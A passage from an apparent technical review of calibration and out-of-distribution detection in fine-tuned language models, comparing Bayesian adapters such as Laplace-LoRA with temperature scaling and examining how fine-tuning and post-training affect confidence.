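The difference was much smaller on ordinary photographs. With all ten CIFAR-10 classes, temperature scaling detected house numbers with an AUROC of 96.1%, and last-layer Laplace with 96.4%. For LSUN, a set of scene photographs, the figures were 92.2% and 92.7%. A normalized transformer limits the length of every input's features, so these results are probably a better guide to its behavior than those on scaled noise.

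A developer can also choose a temperature for each input without a Bayesian method. *Sample-dependent Adaptive Temperature Scaling for Improved Calibration* (2022) trains a small network to predict this temperature from how well the input's features fit each class. The network learns from labelled examples, so nothing guarantees a high temperature for inputs unlike those examples.

### Directions that the training data leave open

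For a two-class last layer, the Laplace covariance is

Σ = (λI + Σₙ pₙ(1 − pₙ)φₙφₙᵀ)⁻¹

where the sum runs over the training examples. In a direction that no training feature uses, the weights keep their full prior variance of 1/λ. An unfamiliar input therefore gets a larger variance if its features point partly in directions that the fine-tuning data left unconstrained. Small datasets leave many such directions. The 640 questions in small Winogrande can constrain at most 640 of the 4,096 directions in Llama-2-7B's final features.

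Suppose every feature vector has length 10 and λ is 1. The training data add a curvature of 99 in one direction and none in a second. An input along the first direction has a variance of 100/(99 + 1) = 1, while an input along the second has a variance of 100/1 = 100. If an input has 3% of its squared length in the second direction and the rest in the first, its variance is about 4. If the split is even, its variance is about 50.

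These differences shrink if the model has memorized its training data. If p rises from 0.5 to 0.999 on the examples behind the curvature of 99, that curvature falls to 0.4. The variance of the familiar input then rises from 1 to 72, while that of the second input stays at 100. Their temperatures are 5.4 and 6.3, so the method does little more than temperature scaling. Normalization makes this more likely because it gives all features nearly the same length, and therefore nearly the same prior variance, so only the training data can create differences between inputs.

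### Gradients from every layer

A Laplace approximation over all layers replaces the features φ with J(x), the gradient of the logit with respect to all the weights the Gaussian covers. *Promises and Pitfalls of the Linearized Laplace in Bayesian Optimization* (2023) describes the result as a Gaussian process in which the similarity between two inputs is the inner product of their gradients. Training data can only reduce the variance of a Gaussian process, so v is at most the prior variance, ‖J(x)‖²/λ.

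In infinitely wide networks with a layer normalization, the kernel bound from *Just One Layer Norm Guarantees Stable Extrapolation* also limits the squared gradient norm ‖J(x)‖². This bounds the all-layer Laplace variance, so the all-layer theorem of Kristiadi and colleagues, which requires that variance to grow, doesn't apply. This report derives the step from the gradient bound to the variance bound, and the result doesn't automatically cover a trained transformer of finite width.

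Miani, Roy and Hauberg (2024), in *Bayes without Underfitting*, prove a guarantee that doesn't require the features to grow. They linearize the network and allow only weight changes that leave every training prediction the same. The variance is then zero at the training points and positive at any input whose gradients aren't combinations of the training gradients. They conclude that OOD inputs are guaranteed a higher variance than the training data. But a new question of a familiar kind usually meets the same condition, so its variance is also positive. The theorem doesn't show that an unfamiliar kind of question gets more variance than a familiar one, or that its variance is large enough to matter.

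Under the standard linearized Laplace approximation, the variance at a training point is provably positive and no greater than the number of outputs. The proof assumes that the curvature of the loss with respect to the outputs is 1, which suits squared error. For a two-class classifier that gives one class probability p, the corresponding limit is 1/(p(1 − p)), which is 4 when p is 0.5 and about 1,000 when p is 0.999. The variance can therefore be very large even for training questions the model has memorised.

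All-layer linearization has one potential advantage. Antorán, Janz and colleagues (2022) point out in *Adapting the Linearised Laplace Model Evidence for Modern Deep Learning* that the last-layer features are part of the full gradient. The rest of the gradient depends on what happens inside earlier layers, so two questions with identical final features can have different all-layer variances, even though their last-layer variances are always the same.

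The length of the gradient also varies, though not necessarily in a helpful way. *On the Importance of Gradients for Detecting Distributional Shifts in the Wild* (2021) found longer gradients for familiar inputs than for unfamiliar ones. But it used the gradients of a loss that compares the prediction with a uniform one, which shrink to zero as the prediction becomes uniform, so the result may not hold for the logit gradients in J. *GradOrth* (2023) flags an input if its gradient has only a small projection onto the main directions found in familiar data. This fits the idea that unfamiliar inputs use directions that familiar data leave unconstrained.

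*Improving predictions of Bayesian neural nets via local linearization* (2020) found that linearized predictions were best at detecting house numbers as unfamiliar inputs to a convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10. Yang and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B on OpenBookQA and tested Laplace-LoRA on unfamiliar subjects. On law questions, expected calibration error was 35.2% for the plain model, 33.6% with Laplace on the last layer and 24.7% with Laplace on all layers.

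A general drop in confidence could explain most of this improvement. The table estimates average confidence as accuracy plus ECE, which assumes that the model is overconfident throughout. The last column, calculated for this report, applies a single temperature of 1.4, chosen to match Laplace-LoRA on OpenBookQA. It treats each average as the confidence of a single prediction and divides the remaining probability equally among three other options.

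| Questions | Plain model | Laplace-LoRA, all layers | One temperature |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenBookQA (familiar) | 94.8% | 85.3% | 85.3% |
| Computer science | 76.2% | 60.9% | 62.6% |
| Engineering | 79.6% | 64.6% | 65.9% |
| Law | 72.6% | 62.0% | 59.4% |
| Health | 82.5% | 67.0% | 68.8% |

The last two columns differ by less than three points on every subject. This rough check gives little sign that Laplace-LoRA reduced confidence much more on unfamiliar questions than a single temperature would have.

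### The arbitrary scale of normalized weights

With bounded features, any guarantee depends on the covariance, but Antorán and colleagues show that normalization can make part of the covariance arbitrary. If a group of weights feeds directly into a normalization, multiplying them all by k leaves every prediction unchanged but divides the corresponding gradients by k. With one prior precision for the whole network, doubling these weights therefore cuts their contribution to the prior variance to a quarter. Their scale depends on training choices such as the learning rate and batch size, which don't indicate how uncertain the model should be.

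Antorán and colleagues prove that the problem disappears if each such group has its own prior precision, chosen using the linearized model's evidence. They also recommend computing this evidence at the weights that are best for the linearized model, rather than at the trained weights. In a small transformer that recognised digits from sets of points, either change alone lowered the NLL from 0.31 to 0.16.

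In LoRA, the frozen weights fix most of these scales, because multiplying the adapter alone by k would change the predictions. But the relative scale of A and B is still arbitrary, since doubling B and halving A leaves the product BA unchanged. This rescaling doubles the gradients for A and halves those for B. With a single prior precision, A's contribution to the prior variance therefore becomes four times as large and B's falls to a quarter. Separate precisions for A and B should remove this dependence on scale, by the same reasoning as in Antorán and colleagues' proof.

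### Variance that grows faster

Kristiadi and colleagues reached a confidence of exactly 1/C far from the data by adding a variance that grows cubically. For a feature vector h with d entries, the extra variance is

(s²/3d) · Σᵢ |hᵢ|³

where s² sets its size. If h grows without limit, this term eventually dominates. But if the squares of the entries always add up to d, the extra variance stays between s²/3 and √d·s²/3. At a width of 768, the upper limit is about 9.2s², and a vector reaches it only if nearly all its length is in one entry. The term then measures how unevenly the length is spread over the entries, and this needn't have anything to do with the training data.

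The proof also assumes that the training data lie near the origin, where the extra variance is negligible. Normalized features all lie about √d from the origin, so familiar inputs get the extra variance too. Kristiadi and colleagues partly avoid this in hidden layers by subtracting the training mean from each entry and dividing by its standard deviation. Because the added variance grows cubically, an entry ten standard deviations from the mean then adds 1,000 times as much as an entry one standard deviation away. This could help detect unfamiliar inputs. But over a limited range, a squared term with a larger multiplier could add just as much variance, so cubic growth no longer provides a guarantee.

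The "none of the above" logit of Rashid and colleagues, a weighted sum of squared features, has the same problem. For normalized inputs, this sum can't exceed a fixed limit, and if the weights are equal, it is the same for every input.

### Heads that measure distance

A Gaussian-process head such as SNGP can work with bounded features, because its mean logits shrink with distance from the training data even if the variance stays small. With a length scale of ℓ, the similarity of two feature vectors a distance r apart is exp(−r²/(2ℓ²)), which falls to 0.14 at r = 2ℓ. Normalized features can be far enough apart for the logits to shrink this way, since two vectors of length √768 can be up to 55 apart.

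A distance-based head needs a suitable length scale, and unfamiliar inputs have to land more than a few length scales from every training example. The table continues the example with features of length 10. It assumes the familiar features lie along the first direction with a logit of 6, and the linear head's trained weights have no component in the second direction. For the distance-based heads, it uses only the mean logit, ignoring any variance.

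| Share of squared length in the open direction | Plain linear head | Last-layer Laplace | Distance-based head, ℓ = 1 | Distance-based head, ℓ = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.998 | 0.994 | 0.998 | 0.998 |
| 3% | 0.997 | 0.976 | 0.79 | 0.996 |
| 25% | 0.994 | 0.83 | 0.50 | 0.97 |
| 50% | 0.986 | 0.72 | 0.50 | 0.87 |

With ℓ = 1, the distance-based head becomes uncertain very quickly, which would be a problem if familiar inputs also varied this much. With ℓ = 5, it is less cautious than last-layer Laplace. The length scale therefore matters as much for this head as the prior precision does for Laplace.

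The two kinds of head also differ in which unfamiliar inputs they can detect. Suppose the training features form two clusters, at (10, 0) and (0, 10). An input at (7.1, 7.1) has no training examples nearby, but it combines two directions that the data constrain, so the linear head gives it a low variance. An input at (−10, 0) has the same variance as one at (10, 0), because the variance is quadratic in the features. Its mean logit has the opposite sign, so the linear head is just as confident in the other class. A distance-based head with ℓ = 1 would be uncertain at both (7.1, 7.1) and (−10, 0).

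Results on small ReLU networks are mixed. Kristiadi and colleagues compared last-layer Laplace with deep kernel learning. Deep kernel learning was slightly better at detecting scene photographs when trained on CIFAR-10 (AUROC of 93.4% against 92.7%) but much worse when trained on CIFAR-100 (69.7% against 82.6%). On MNIST, it lowered confidence on the scaled noise to 58.6%, compared with 99.9% for last-layer Laplace, but the ideal is 10%.

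Neither kind of head works if the encoder maps an unfamiliar input close to a familiar one. With a linear head, the standard deviation of the logit can change by at most √λ_max times the distance between the two feature vectors. In the example, λ_max is 1 and the familiar input has a standard deviation of 1, so an unfamiliar input 0.1 away has a standard deviation of at most 1.1. With a distance-based head and ℓ = 1, the similarity between the two is 0.995. In BERT's transformer layers, Liu and colleagues relied on pretraining to keep different sentences apart. Fine-tuning could undo that separation, because its loss depends only on distinctions that help predict the training answers.

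## What fine-tuning does to the caution gained in pretraining

*Is Fine-tuning Needed?* (Uppaal, Hu and Li, 2023) tests how well a language model's features separate familiar from unfamiliar text before and after fine-tuning. Most earlier researchers had assumed that fine-tuning would help. *A Survey on Out-of-Distribution Detection in NLP* (Lang, Zheng and colleagues, 2023) lists many methods that fine-tune a model to widen the gap between familiar and unfamiliar text.

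### Distance scores with and without fine-tuning

Uppaal and colleagues used RoBERTa-base, which has about 125 million weights, and two strangeness scores. One was the Mahalanobis distance, which Fort and colleagues had used for images. The other was the distance from an input's features to those of the nearest training example, after scaling all feature vectors to length 1. Neither score needs a trained classifier, so the researchers could also apply both to the pretrained model before fine-tuning, using the task's training data only as a reference set.

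They compared this model with three versions that were each fine-tuned for ten epochs. The first minimised NLL as usual. The second continued pretraining on the task's own text before fine-tuning. The third added a contrastive loss, which pulls the features of texts in the same class together and pushes different classes apart.

In one test, the familiar data were posts from twenty internet discussion groups (20 Newsgroups), and the OOD inputs were sentence pairs from RTE, a dataset for testing whether one sentence follows from another. With the Mahalanobis distance, the model had an FPR95 of 0% before fine-tuning, so it missed none of the OOD inputs. The best fine-tuned version, which used the contrastive loss, missed 24.8%. The table compares the model before fine-tuning with the model after ordinary fine-tuning.

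| Familiar data | OOD inputs | AUROC, untouched | AUROC, fine-tuned | FPR95, untouched | FPR95, fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 Newsgroups | RTE sentence pairs | 1.000 | 0.945 | 0% | 28.5% |
| 20 Newsgroups | IMDB film reviews | 0.990 | 0.961 | 1.2% | 20.6% |
| IMDB film reviews | SST-2 film reviews | 0.996 | 0.893 | 0.4% | 61.8% |
| News articles | News on other topics | 0.550 | 0.887 | 93.9% | 47.9% |

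The order is reversed in the last row, where the researchers split one collection of news articles by topic and treated some topics as OOD. The model without fine-tuning had an AUROC of 0.550, barely better than guessing, compared with 0.877 after contrastive fine-tuning and 0.887 after ordinary fine-tuning. The gap was smaller with the nearest-neighbour score, which gave 0.816 without fine-tuning and 0.924 after ordinary fine-tuning.

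The near-perfect results are for texts from different datasets. These can differ in length and format as well as subject, so they may be easier to tell apart than the unfamiliar questions real users ask. A detector can also flag inputs that the classifier could have classified correctly. For example, IMDB and SST-2 both contain film reviews, so a model trained to judge sentiment on one may well be right about the other. Uppaal and colleagues acknowledge that abstaining on all OOD inputs is more conservative than abstaining only when the answer is doubtful.

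### From domain clusters to class clusters

Uppaal and colleagues explain both results by how the model's features cluster. Before fine-tuning, all newsgroup posts form one tight cluster, and text from another source forms a separate one. The average features of different newsgroups are 1.5 degrees apart, while a typical post is 4.3 degrees from its own group's average. The model therefore distinguishes newsgroup posts from other text very well but hardly distinguishes one newsgroup from another.

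Fine-tuning splits this cluster into one cluster per class. After a single epoch, the class averages were about 90 degrees apart. The fine-tuned model fits an OOD sentence to these classes too, which places the sentence between the clusters it most resembles. It is then harder to separate from familiar posts than it was before fine-tuning, when it had its own cluster.

When the new classes come from the same source as the familiar ones, they don't form a separate domain cluster that fine-tuning could erase. An article on an unknown topic starts out among the familiar articles, and fine-tuning separates the topics enough to make it stand out. The out-of-scope requests in Liu and colleagues' BERT experiment were probably closer to this case, because they resembled the in-scope requests in style and purpose. Fine-tuning the encoder may therefore have helped SNGP detect them, even though it would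 have hurt the detection of text from a different source.

### What changes as training continues

For the first three dataset pairs in the table, distance-based detection got worse with more training, and Uppaal and colleagues recommend early stopping as a compromise. How well this works depends on the task. With 20 Newsgroups and RTE, FPR95 rose from 0% to 22.1% after one epoch of ordinary fine-tuning, and only to 28.5% after nine more. Stopping after one epoch would also have left classification accuracy at 79.1% instead of 85.8%. With the two sets of film reviews, FPR95 was 25.4% after one epoch and 61.8% after ten, while accuracy stayed near 94%, so stopping early would have sacrificed almost no accuracy.

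Longer training made the features worse for detecting OOD inputs, but it improved detection based on the classifier's own confidence. The AUROC of confidence rose from 0.757 after one epoch to 0.833 after ten for detecting RTE, and from 0.699 to 0.781 for SST-2. Confidence did worse than the Mahalanobis distance throughout.

Another option is to freeze the encoder and train only a new output layer, which leaves the features unchanged. But on 20 Newsgroups, this reached about 61% accuracy after 100 epochs, compared with 86% after ten epochs of full fine-tuning.

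### Calibration before and after

*Preserving Pre-trained Features Helps Calibrate Fine-tuned Language Models* (He, Chen and Zhu, 2023) examines how fine-tuning affects a model's probabilities. RoBERTa is pretrained to fill in hidden words. With the usual 15% of words hidden, the pretrained model's expected calibration error (ECE) was between 2.7% and 7.5% on seven collections of text. With half the words hidden, ECE rose only to between 4.3% and 10.1%.

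The researchers then fine-tuned the model to judge whether two questions from Quora mean the same thing. After three epochs, its ECE was 2.4% on other Quora questions but 10.1% on pairs of tweets. They also tested it on encyclopedia text, to which the task doesn't apply. Its average confidence on this text was higher than on the Quora questions throughout training and reached nearly 100%.

The model's high confidence on encyclopedia text resembles that of a ReLU network far from its data, but the text was ordinary English, and the confidence can be explained without growing logits. Early stopping wouldn't have fixed the problem, because the model was most confident on this text from the start. Temperature scaling wouldn't have fixed it either, because it can't change how inputs rank by confidence in a two-class task. The model may have learned to answer "not a paraphrase" whenever it found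 no sign of one. Its confidence would then be less absurd than it looks, but still useless for detecting unfamiliar text.

The comparison is limited because filling in words and judging paraphrases are different tasks. The pretrained model can't judge paraphrases, so He and colleagues couldn't measure its calibration on that task before fine-tuning.

*Unveiling Uncertainty* (2024) tested models that answer questions about images on the same tasks before and after fine-tuning. Calibration worsened on some datasets but improved more often. In the LLaVA models it tested, the language component had learned to follow instructions before the image training, so it had probably lost some calibration by then. Even so, the result is evidence that fine-tuning doesn't always damage calibration.

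### Holding the model close to its pretrained state

If fine-tuning causes overconfidence by overwriting pretrained features, limiting how far the model moves should help. He and colleagues compared several ways to do this. One adds a penalty on the distance between the current weights w and the pretrained weights w₀:

½λ‖w − w₀‖²

Another, called Mixout, randomly resets some weights to their pretrained values at each training step. The researchers' own method constrains the model's predictions instead. While it learns the new task, the model keeps filling in hidden words in encyclopedia text, and the loss becomes

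NLL on the task + α · KL(pretrained predictions ‖ current predictions) + β‖features‖

The KL term grows as the model's guesses for the hidden words move away from those of the pretrained model. The last term discourages long feature vectors. The table gives ECE in percent, without temperature scaling, averaged over five training runs. For each task, OOD means a different dataset of the same type.

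| Method | Inference, familiar | Inference, OOD | Paraphrase, familiar | Paraphrase, OOD | Commonsense, familiar | Commonsense, OOD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | 2.2 | 4.1 | 2.4 | 10.1 | 1.4 | 8.8 |
| LoRA | 1.3 | 1.7 | 1.1 | 8.6 | 5.1 | 4.4 |
| Penalty on weights | 1.7 | 0.9 | 1.3 | 8.0 | 1.3 | 8.2 |
| Mixout | 1.7 | 1.1 | 1.2 | 5.8 | 0.8 | 7.5 |
| Penalty on predictions | 1.1 | 1.2 | 0.9 | 1.3 | 1.9 | 5.2 |

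Every method in the table lowered ECE on OOD data. The penalty on predictions had the most consistent effect and kept accuracy on familiar data within one point of full fine-tuning. It also greatly reduced overconfidence on the encyclopedia text, while LoRA and the penalty on weights reduced it only slightly. But He and colleagues applied the penalty on predictions using text from the same encyclopedia collection, so the test doesn't show how well the method would work on kinds of text not used in training.

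LoRA was better calibrated than full fine-tuning in five of the six columns, but it was two to four points less accurate on familiar data. *BaseCal* (Tan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) also cites earlier evidence that overconfidence increases with the number of weights trained.

LoRA doesn't prevent severe overconfidence. Yang and colleagues' model, fine-tuned with plain LoRA, had an expected calibration error (ECE) of 31.2% after many passes through the small Winogrande training set. RoBERTa's ECE on familiar data stayed below 2.5% when He and colleagues trained all its weights for three epochs on much larger datasets. The models and tasks differ too, but repeated training on a small dataset is a more likely cause of Yang and colleagues' result than the number of trainable weights.

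### Instruction training and reinforcement learning

Developers of chat models usually follow pretraining with several more training stages, together called post-training. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to reproduce example answers. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), it learns to produce answers that score highly under a model of people's preferences. In direct preference optimization (DPO), it learns from pairs of better and worse answers, without a separate preference model.

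The *GPT-4 Technical Report* (OpenAI, 2023) compared GPT-4's confidence with its accuracy on multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a test that covers 57 subjects. The pretrained model was highly calibrated, but its calibration was significantly worse after post-training. The report doesn't separate the effects of the different stages of post-training.

The training objective may explain this. Suppose that A is correct 60% of the time on a certain kind of two-option question. A model minimises NLL by giving A a probability of 0.6. If the model instead earns 1 point for each correct answer, it averages 0.52 points by choosing A 60% of the time and 0.6 by always choosing A, so maximising reward pushes the probability of A towards 1. Evaluation can encourage the same behaviour. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) points out that most benchmarks score "I don't know"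 the same as a wrong answer, so guessing is always the better strategy.

Nakkiran and colleagues tested this explanation on three versions of Mistral-7B: the base model, one with supervised fine-tuning, and one with supervised fine-tuning followed by DPO. The DPO version was significantly miscalibrated, while the other two were better calibrated. This fits their theory, which predicts calibration only for models trained to minimise NLL or a similar loss.

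Results on Olmo2-7B, an open model with published checkpoints, suggest that supervised fine-tuning can also worsen calibration. Tan and colleagues measured ECE on trivia questions, using the average probability of the answer's tokens as the confidence. ECE was 16.3% after supervised fine-tuning, 19.6% after DPO and 21.2% after a final stage of reinforcement learning with automatically checked answers. All three versions were worse calibrated than the base model. This is consistent with the theory, because minimising NLL on example conversations doesn't necessarily give calibrated answers to trivia questions. The two research groups measured confidence differently, so their results aren't directly comparable.

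*Know When You're Wrong* (2026) found that further supervised fine-tuning restored good calibration in Qwen3-4B-Instruct, whose developers had ended its training with reinforcement learning. But the fine-tuning data covered the same seven benchmarks as the tests, so this is evidence only about familiar tasks.

Recent models are still overconfident. *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (2026) reports an ECE above 30% for every model in a comparison on competition mathematics, and finds that reinforcement learning with checkable answers increased overconfidence. Larger models have lower ECE, but it is still high. In Tan and colleagues' trivia tests, it fell from 34.1% for the 7-billion-weight version of Qwen2.5-Instruct to 20.9% for the 72-billion-weight version.

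The chat format may account for part of the effect. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* cites evidence that instruction-tuned models are more confident in an answer when it appears as their own output than when the user supplies it. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) cites work that identified instruction tuning and synthetic training data as the main causes of miscalibration.

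### Bayesian adapters or the untouched model?

These results support part of the case for Bayesian adapters. If fine-tuning on a small dataset causes the overconfidence, as *Bayesian-LoRA* assumes, a distribution over the adapter's weights addresses the cause. But this argument is weaker for RLHF, because the objective itself rewards certainty, and more uncertainty about the weights wouldn't change the objective.

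Training a Bayesian adapter can also pull the model towards its pretrained state, much as He and colleagues' penalties do. The adapter's prior usually has a mean of zero, and an adapter of zero leaves the pretrained model unchanged. BLoB and Bayesian-LoRA penalise distance from the prior, so they also keep the model close to its pretrained state. Kuśmierczyk and colleagues found that a strong enough penalty of this kind made even the plain weights of RoBERTa-large well calibrated. We therefore can't tell from a Bayesian adapter's good results alone how much comes from averaging over adapters and how much from staying close to the pretrained model.

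He and colleagues provide one direct comparison of the two ideas by including published results for Bayesian Attention Belief Networks, which make a transformer's attention weights random. These networks had an OOD ECE of 2.7%, 9.4% and 9.7% on the three tasks, compared with 1.2%, 1.3% and 5.2% for the penalty on predictions. Because they randomise attention rather than an adapter, the comparison gives only indirect evidence about methods such as BLoB.

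A developer can also use the pretrained model to detect unfamiliar inputs and the fine-tuned one to answer questions. LoRA makes this easy because switching off the adapter restores the pretrained model. Checking a question with Uppaal and colleagues' distance score would then take one extra run, while BLoB takes ten runs per question. Uppaal and colleagues' results suggest that the score would work well for detecting text from a different source but badly for detecting new classes from the same source.

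To calibrate a post-trained model, Tan and colleagues took its confidence in an answer to be the average probability that the base model gave to the answer's tokens. Across three models and five question sets, this lowered the average ECE from 37.0% to 16.4%. Temperature scaling with labelled answers lowered it to 8.7%, and did better than the base-model method in 12 of the 15 comparisons.

Temperature scaling lost much of this advantage when the questions changed. When the researchers fitted a temperature for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on one question set and used it on another, ECE averaged 8.9 percentage points higher than on the original set. They also tried a version of their own method that needs less computation. It learns a linear map from the post-trained model's final features to those of the base model, and its ECE hardly changed on new question sets. The success of such a simple map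 suggests that post-training leaves much of the information needed for calibration in the features, even when the model's probabilities no longer reflect it.

The base model's confidence is a less reliable guide when the two models choose different answers. Suppose the base model gives B a probability of 0.5 and the post-trained model chooses A. The 0.5 estimates how often B is right, so it is little help in judging A, and post-training may have improved the answer. *Your Pre-trained LLM is Secretly an Unsupervised Confidence Calibrator* (Luo, Wang and colleagues, 2025) shows that adjusting the temperature to match the two models' probabilities on such questions can push the temperature towards infinity and make the post-trained model underconfident.

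They therefore fit the temperature only on questions where the two models agree, which requires no labels. On MMLU, this lowered the average ECE of Gemma-3-12B-Instruct from 23.7% to 8.6%, compared with 9.8% for temperature scaling with labels. The labelled method fit a separate temperature for each of the 57 subjects, so it probably had few examples for each. The base model can also come from a different family. With Gemma-3-12B as the base model, GPT-4o's ECE on medical questions fell from 21.2% to 7.0%.

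## Does Bayesian fine-tuning beat temperature scaling?

For matching a fine-tuned model's probabilities to its accuracy on familiar questions, temperature scaling usually does about as well as a Bayesian adapter and takes far less compute. The case for Bayesian methods is stronger in some other situations. Which method is better depends on how many labelled answers the developer can hold out, how much training data there is, and how much fine-tuning improves on the pretrained model. It also depends on whether the questions change after training, and on whether the developer needs to rank questions by uncertainty or only needs probabilities that are right on average.

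### How to fit a temperature

The developer runs the fine-tuned model once on N held-out questions, stores the logits, and looks for the positive number T that minimises

NLL(T) = −(1/N) Σₙ log softmax(zₙ/T)[yₙ]

where zₙ holds the logits for question n and yₙ is the right answer. As a function of 1/T this loss is convex, so a simple search can't get stuck in a false minimum. At the best temperature,

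average of zₙ[yₙ] = average of Σₖ pₙₖ zₙ[k]

The left side is the average logit of the right answer. The right side is what that average should be if the model's probabilities pₙₖ were correct. In an overconfident model the right side is larger, and raising T lowers it.

Suppose a model chooses between two options, always with a logit gap of 4, and is right 75% of the time. Its confidence is 0.98 and its NLL is 1.02. The best temperature, 3.64, lowers the confidence to 0.75 and the NLL to 0.56.

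Fitting the temperature can fail when there are very few labels. If the model answers every held-out question correctly, the NLL keeps falling as T shrinks towards zero, so the fitted model assigns a probability near 1 to its top answer on every question. Kuśmierczyk and colleagues got erratic results with 13 held-out examples.

Temperature scaling is also simpler. Training stays the same, each question takes one run of the model, and the developer needs access only to the logits. Bayesian adapters need access to the weights, and most also need repeated runs or gradients.

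### What one number cannot change

Dividing all the logits by the same positive number keeps them in the same order, so the model gives the same answers as before, including the wrong ones.

An unfamiliar question with the same logits as an easy one also gets the same confidence, whatever the temperature. Changing the temperature can change how questions rank by confidence only if they have more than two options, and even then the ranking depends only on the logits. For example, logits of (10, 8, 8) and (10, 8.8, 0) give confidences of 0.79 and 0.77 at a temperature of 1, but 0.49 and 0.59 at a temperature of 3.

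Temperature scaling does not fix the ReLU limit either. At a temperature of 2, the network with a logit gap of 0.5δ still reaches a confidence of 0.993, but at δ = 20 instead of δ = 10. In the earlier BERT-sized example, the same temperature would lower the maximum gap from 13.9 to 6.9, which still allows a confidence of 0.999.

### Laplace-LoRA with the same held-out data

Yang and colleagues compared the two approaches on Llama-2-7B, holding out a fifth of each training set. They used the held-out questions to decide when to stop training, and then to fit both the temperature and Laplace-LoRA's prior precision λ by minimising NLL. The table gives results for the version of Laplace-LoRA that covers all the adapters.

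| Task | ECE, plain | ECE, temperature | ECE, Laplace | NLL, plain | NLL, temperature | NLL, Laplace |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Winogrande, small | 30.8 | 12.8 | 7.8 | 2.75 | 0.68 | 0.66 |
| ARC-Challenge | 26.1 | 4.6 | 7.5 | 1.64 | 0.90 | 0.86 |
| ARC-Easy | 8.9 | 4.7 | 3.4 | 0.54 | 0.43 | 0.41 |
| Winogrande, medium | 24.9 | 6.3 | 4.8 | 2.43 | 0.58 | 0.55 |
| OpenBookQA | 9.8 | 7.2 | 3.5 | 0.71 | 0.67 | 0.62 |
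| BoolQ | 7.4 | 2.5 | 1.9 | 0.43 | 0.35 | 0.34 |

Laplace-LoRA had lower NLL than temperature scaling on every task and lower ECE on all but ARC-Challenge. The NLL differences were small, between 0.01 and 0.05. On small Winogrande, temperature scaling reduced the plain model's NLL from 2.75 to 0.68, and Laplace-LoRA reduced it to 0.66. On ARC-Challenge, Laplace-LoRA's accuracy was also two percentage points higher, which may explain some of its lead in NLL there. In the same comparison on two sizes of RoBERTa, with six tasks each, the two methods' NLLs never differed by more than 0.02.

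Laplace-LoRA acts much like a separate temperature for each input. Here its overall strength is tuned on the same held-out answers as T, so this comparison is a good test of what the Gaussian adds. The small gap in NLL suggests that varying the strength between inputs made little difference on familiar questions.

Neither method did well on small Winogrande, where a constant confidence of 67% would have given a lower NLL (0.63). One likely reason is that an adapter gives some wrong answers a very large logit gap once it has memorised its training set. A temperature high enough to shrink those gaps also pushes confidence close to 50% on answers with moderate gaps.

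A developer could address this by adding a second number, b, and setting the confidence in a two-option answer to σ(gap/T + b). With b = 0, this is ordinary temperature scaling, and with a very large T, it gives almost the same confidence for every answer. The best T and b therefore fit the held-out data at least as well as temperature scaling or a single constant confidence, although they could overfit if there are few labels.

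### Is holding out data a fair price?

One of Laplace-LoRA's main advantages is that it can choose λ without held-out answers, and splitting the data removes that advantage. A developer with a fixed supply of labels has to choose between training on all of them and saving some to fit a temperature. We can approximate that choice by comparing two sets of results from Yang and colleagues. Laplace-LoRA, trained on all the data with λ chosen by the evidence, had an NLL of 0.60 on small Winogrande, compared with 0.68 for temperature scaling after the split. It was also slightly ahead on ARC-Challenge, OpenBookQA and BoolQ. Temperature scaling was ahead on ARC-Easy (0.43 against 0.49) and medium Winogrande (0.58 against 0.63).

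The comparison is rough because the held-out questions were also used to decide when to stop training. Still, Laplace-LoRA had its largest advantage on the smallest training set, as we would expect if labels explain the difference.

That advantage disappears if choosing λ by the evidence gives a bad value. On ARC-Challenge with Qwen3-8B, Samplawski and colleagues measured an ECE of 42.9% for Laplace-LoRA and 7.9% for plain fine-tuning. Fitting a temperature to 299 held-out questions reduced the ECE to 2.8%. A developer without held-out labels could not have noticed that Laplace-LoRA had made calibration far worse.

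Even fewer labels may be enough, perhaps about 51. Temperature scaling usually beat Kuśmierczyk and colleagues' estimated prior once there were 256 examples in total, and 51 is about a fifth of that.

*Bayesian-LoRA*, by contrast, seems to favor Bayesian fine-tuning, which had a lower ECE than temperature scaling on four of six tasks. But its temperature-scaling figures for ARC-Challenge and small Winogrande are the same as those Yang and colleagues published in 2023, so this baseline probably lacked the label smoothing that the Bayesian adapters had. A fairer test would apply temperature scaling to an ordinary adapter trained with the same smoothing.

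### A wider test on newer models

The broadest comparison is *Bayesian Adaptation Gym*, which Samplawski and colleagues released in June 2026. They fine-tuned Qwen3 language models with 0.6 to 14 billion weights and Qwen3-VL models, which also accept images and have 2 to 8 billion weights. They compared plain fine-tuning (with and without weight decay) to temperature scaling, Laplace-LoRA, BLoB, ScalaBL, the training-free method of Shi and colleagues, dropout at test time, and ensembles of ten adapters. Each result is an average over four training runs.

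Each Bayesian method used the settings from its original code, while temperature scaling used a temperature fitted to each dataset. This may have favoured temperature scaling, although someone who downloads one of these methods would probably start with the same settings.

They argue that the usual question-answering tests are a poor measure of Bayesian fine-tuning because they leave little room for improvement. A model that could already answer the questions gains almost nothing from the adapter, so the Bayesian method becomes a computationally demanding way to recalibrate it. The table shows results for plain fine-tuning on models with 8 billion weights. SLAKE asks yes-or-no questions about medical scans, and MathVerse asks mathematics questions about diagrams. In Circuit Logic, the model works out whether a drawn circuit outputs true or false. In SymbolicRegressionQA, which the researchers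 created, it picks the equation that produced a plotted curve.

| Task | Training examples | Accuracy before and after | NLL before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | 1,119 | 91.2%, 91.8% | 0.95, 0.83 |
| Winogrande, small | 640 | 51.1%, 76.0% | 1.66, 2.61 |
| SLAKE | 1,681 | 78.9%, 89.2% | 0.78, 0.98 |
| MathVerse | 1,465 | 50.2%, 51.3% | 1.75, 4.76 |
| Circuit Logic | 10,000 | 38.7%, 84.2% | 2.01, 0.29 |
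| SymbolicRegressionQA | 10,000 | 67.3%, 96.6% | 1.92, 0.09 |

On the low-headroom tasks, the Bayesian methods had little or no advantage over temperature scaling. With Qwen3-8B on OpenBookQA, temperature scaling lowered the ECE from 5.6% to 3.3%. BLoB also reached 3.3%, and ScalaBL reached 2.6%. All three methods had NLLs between 0.21 and 0.22.

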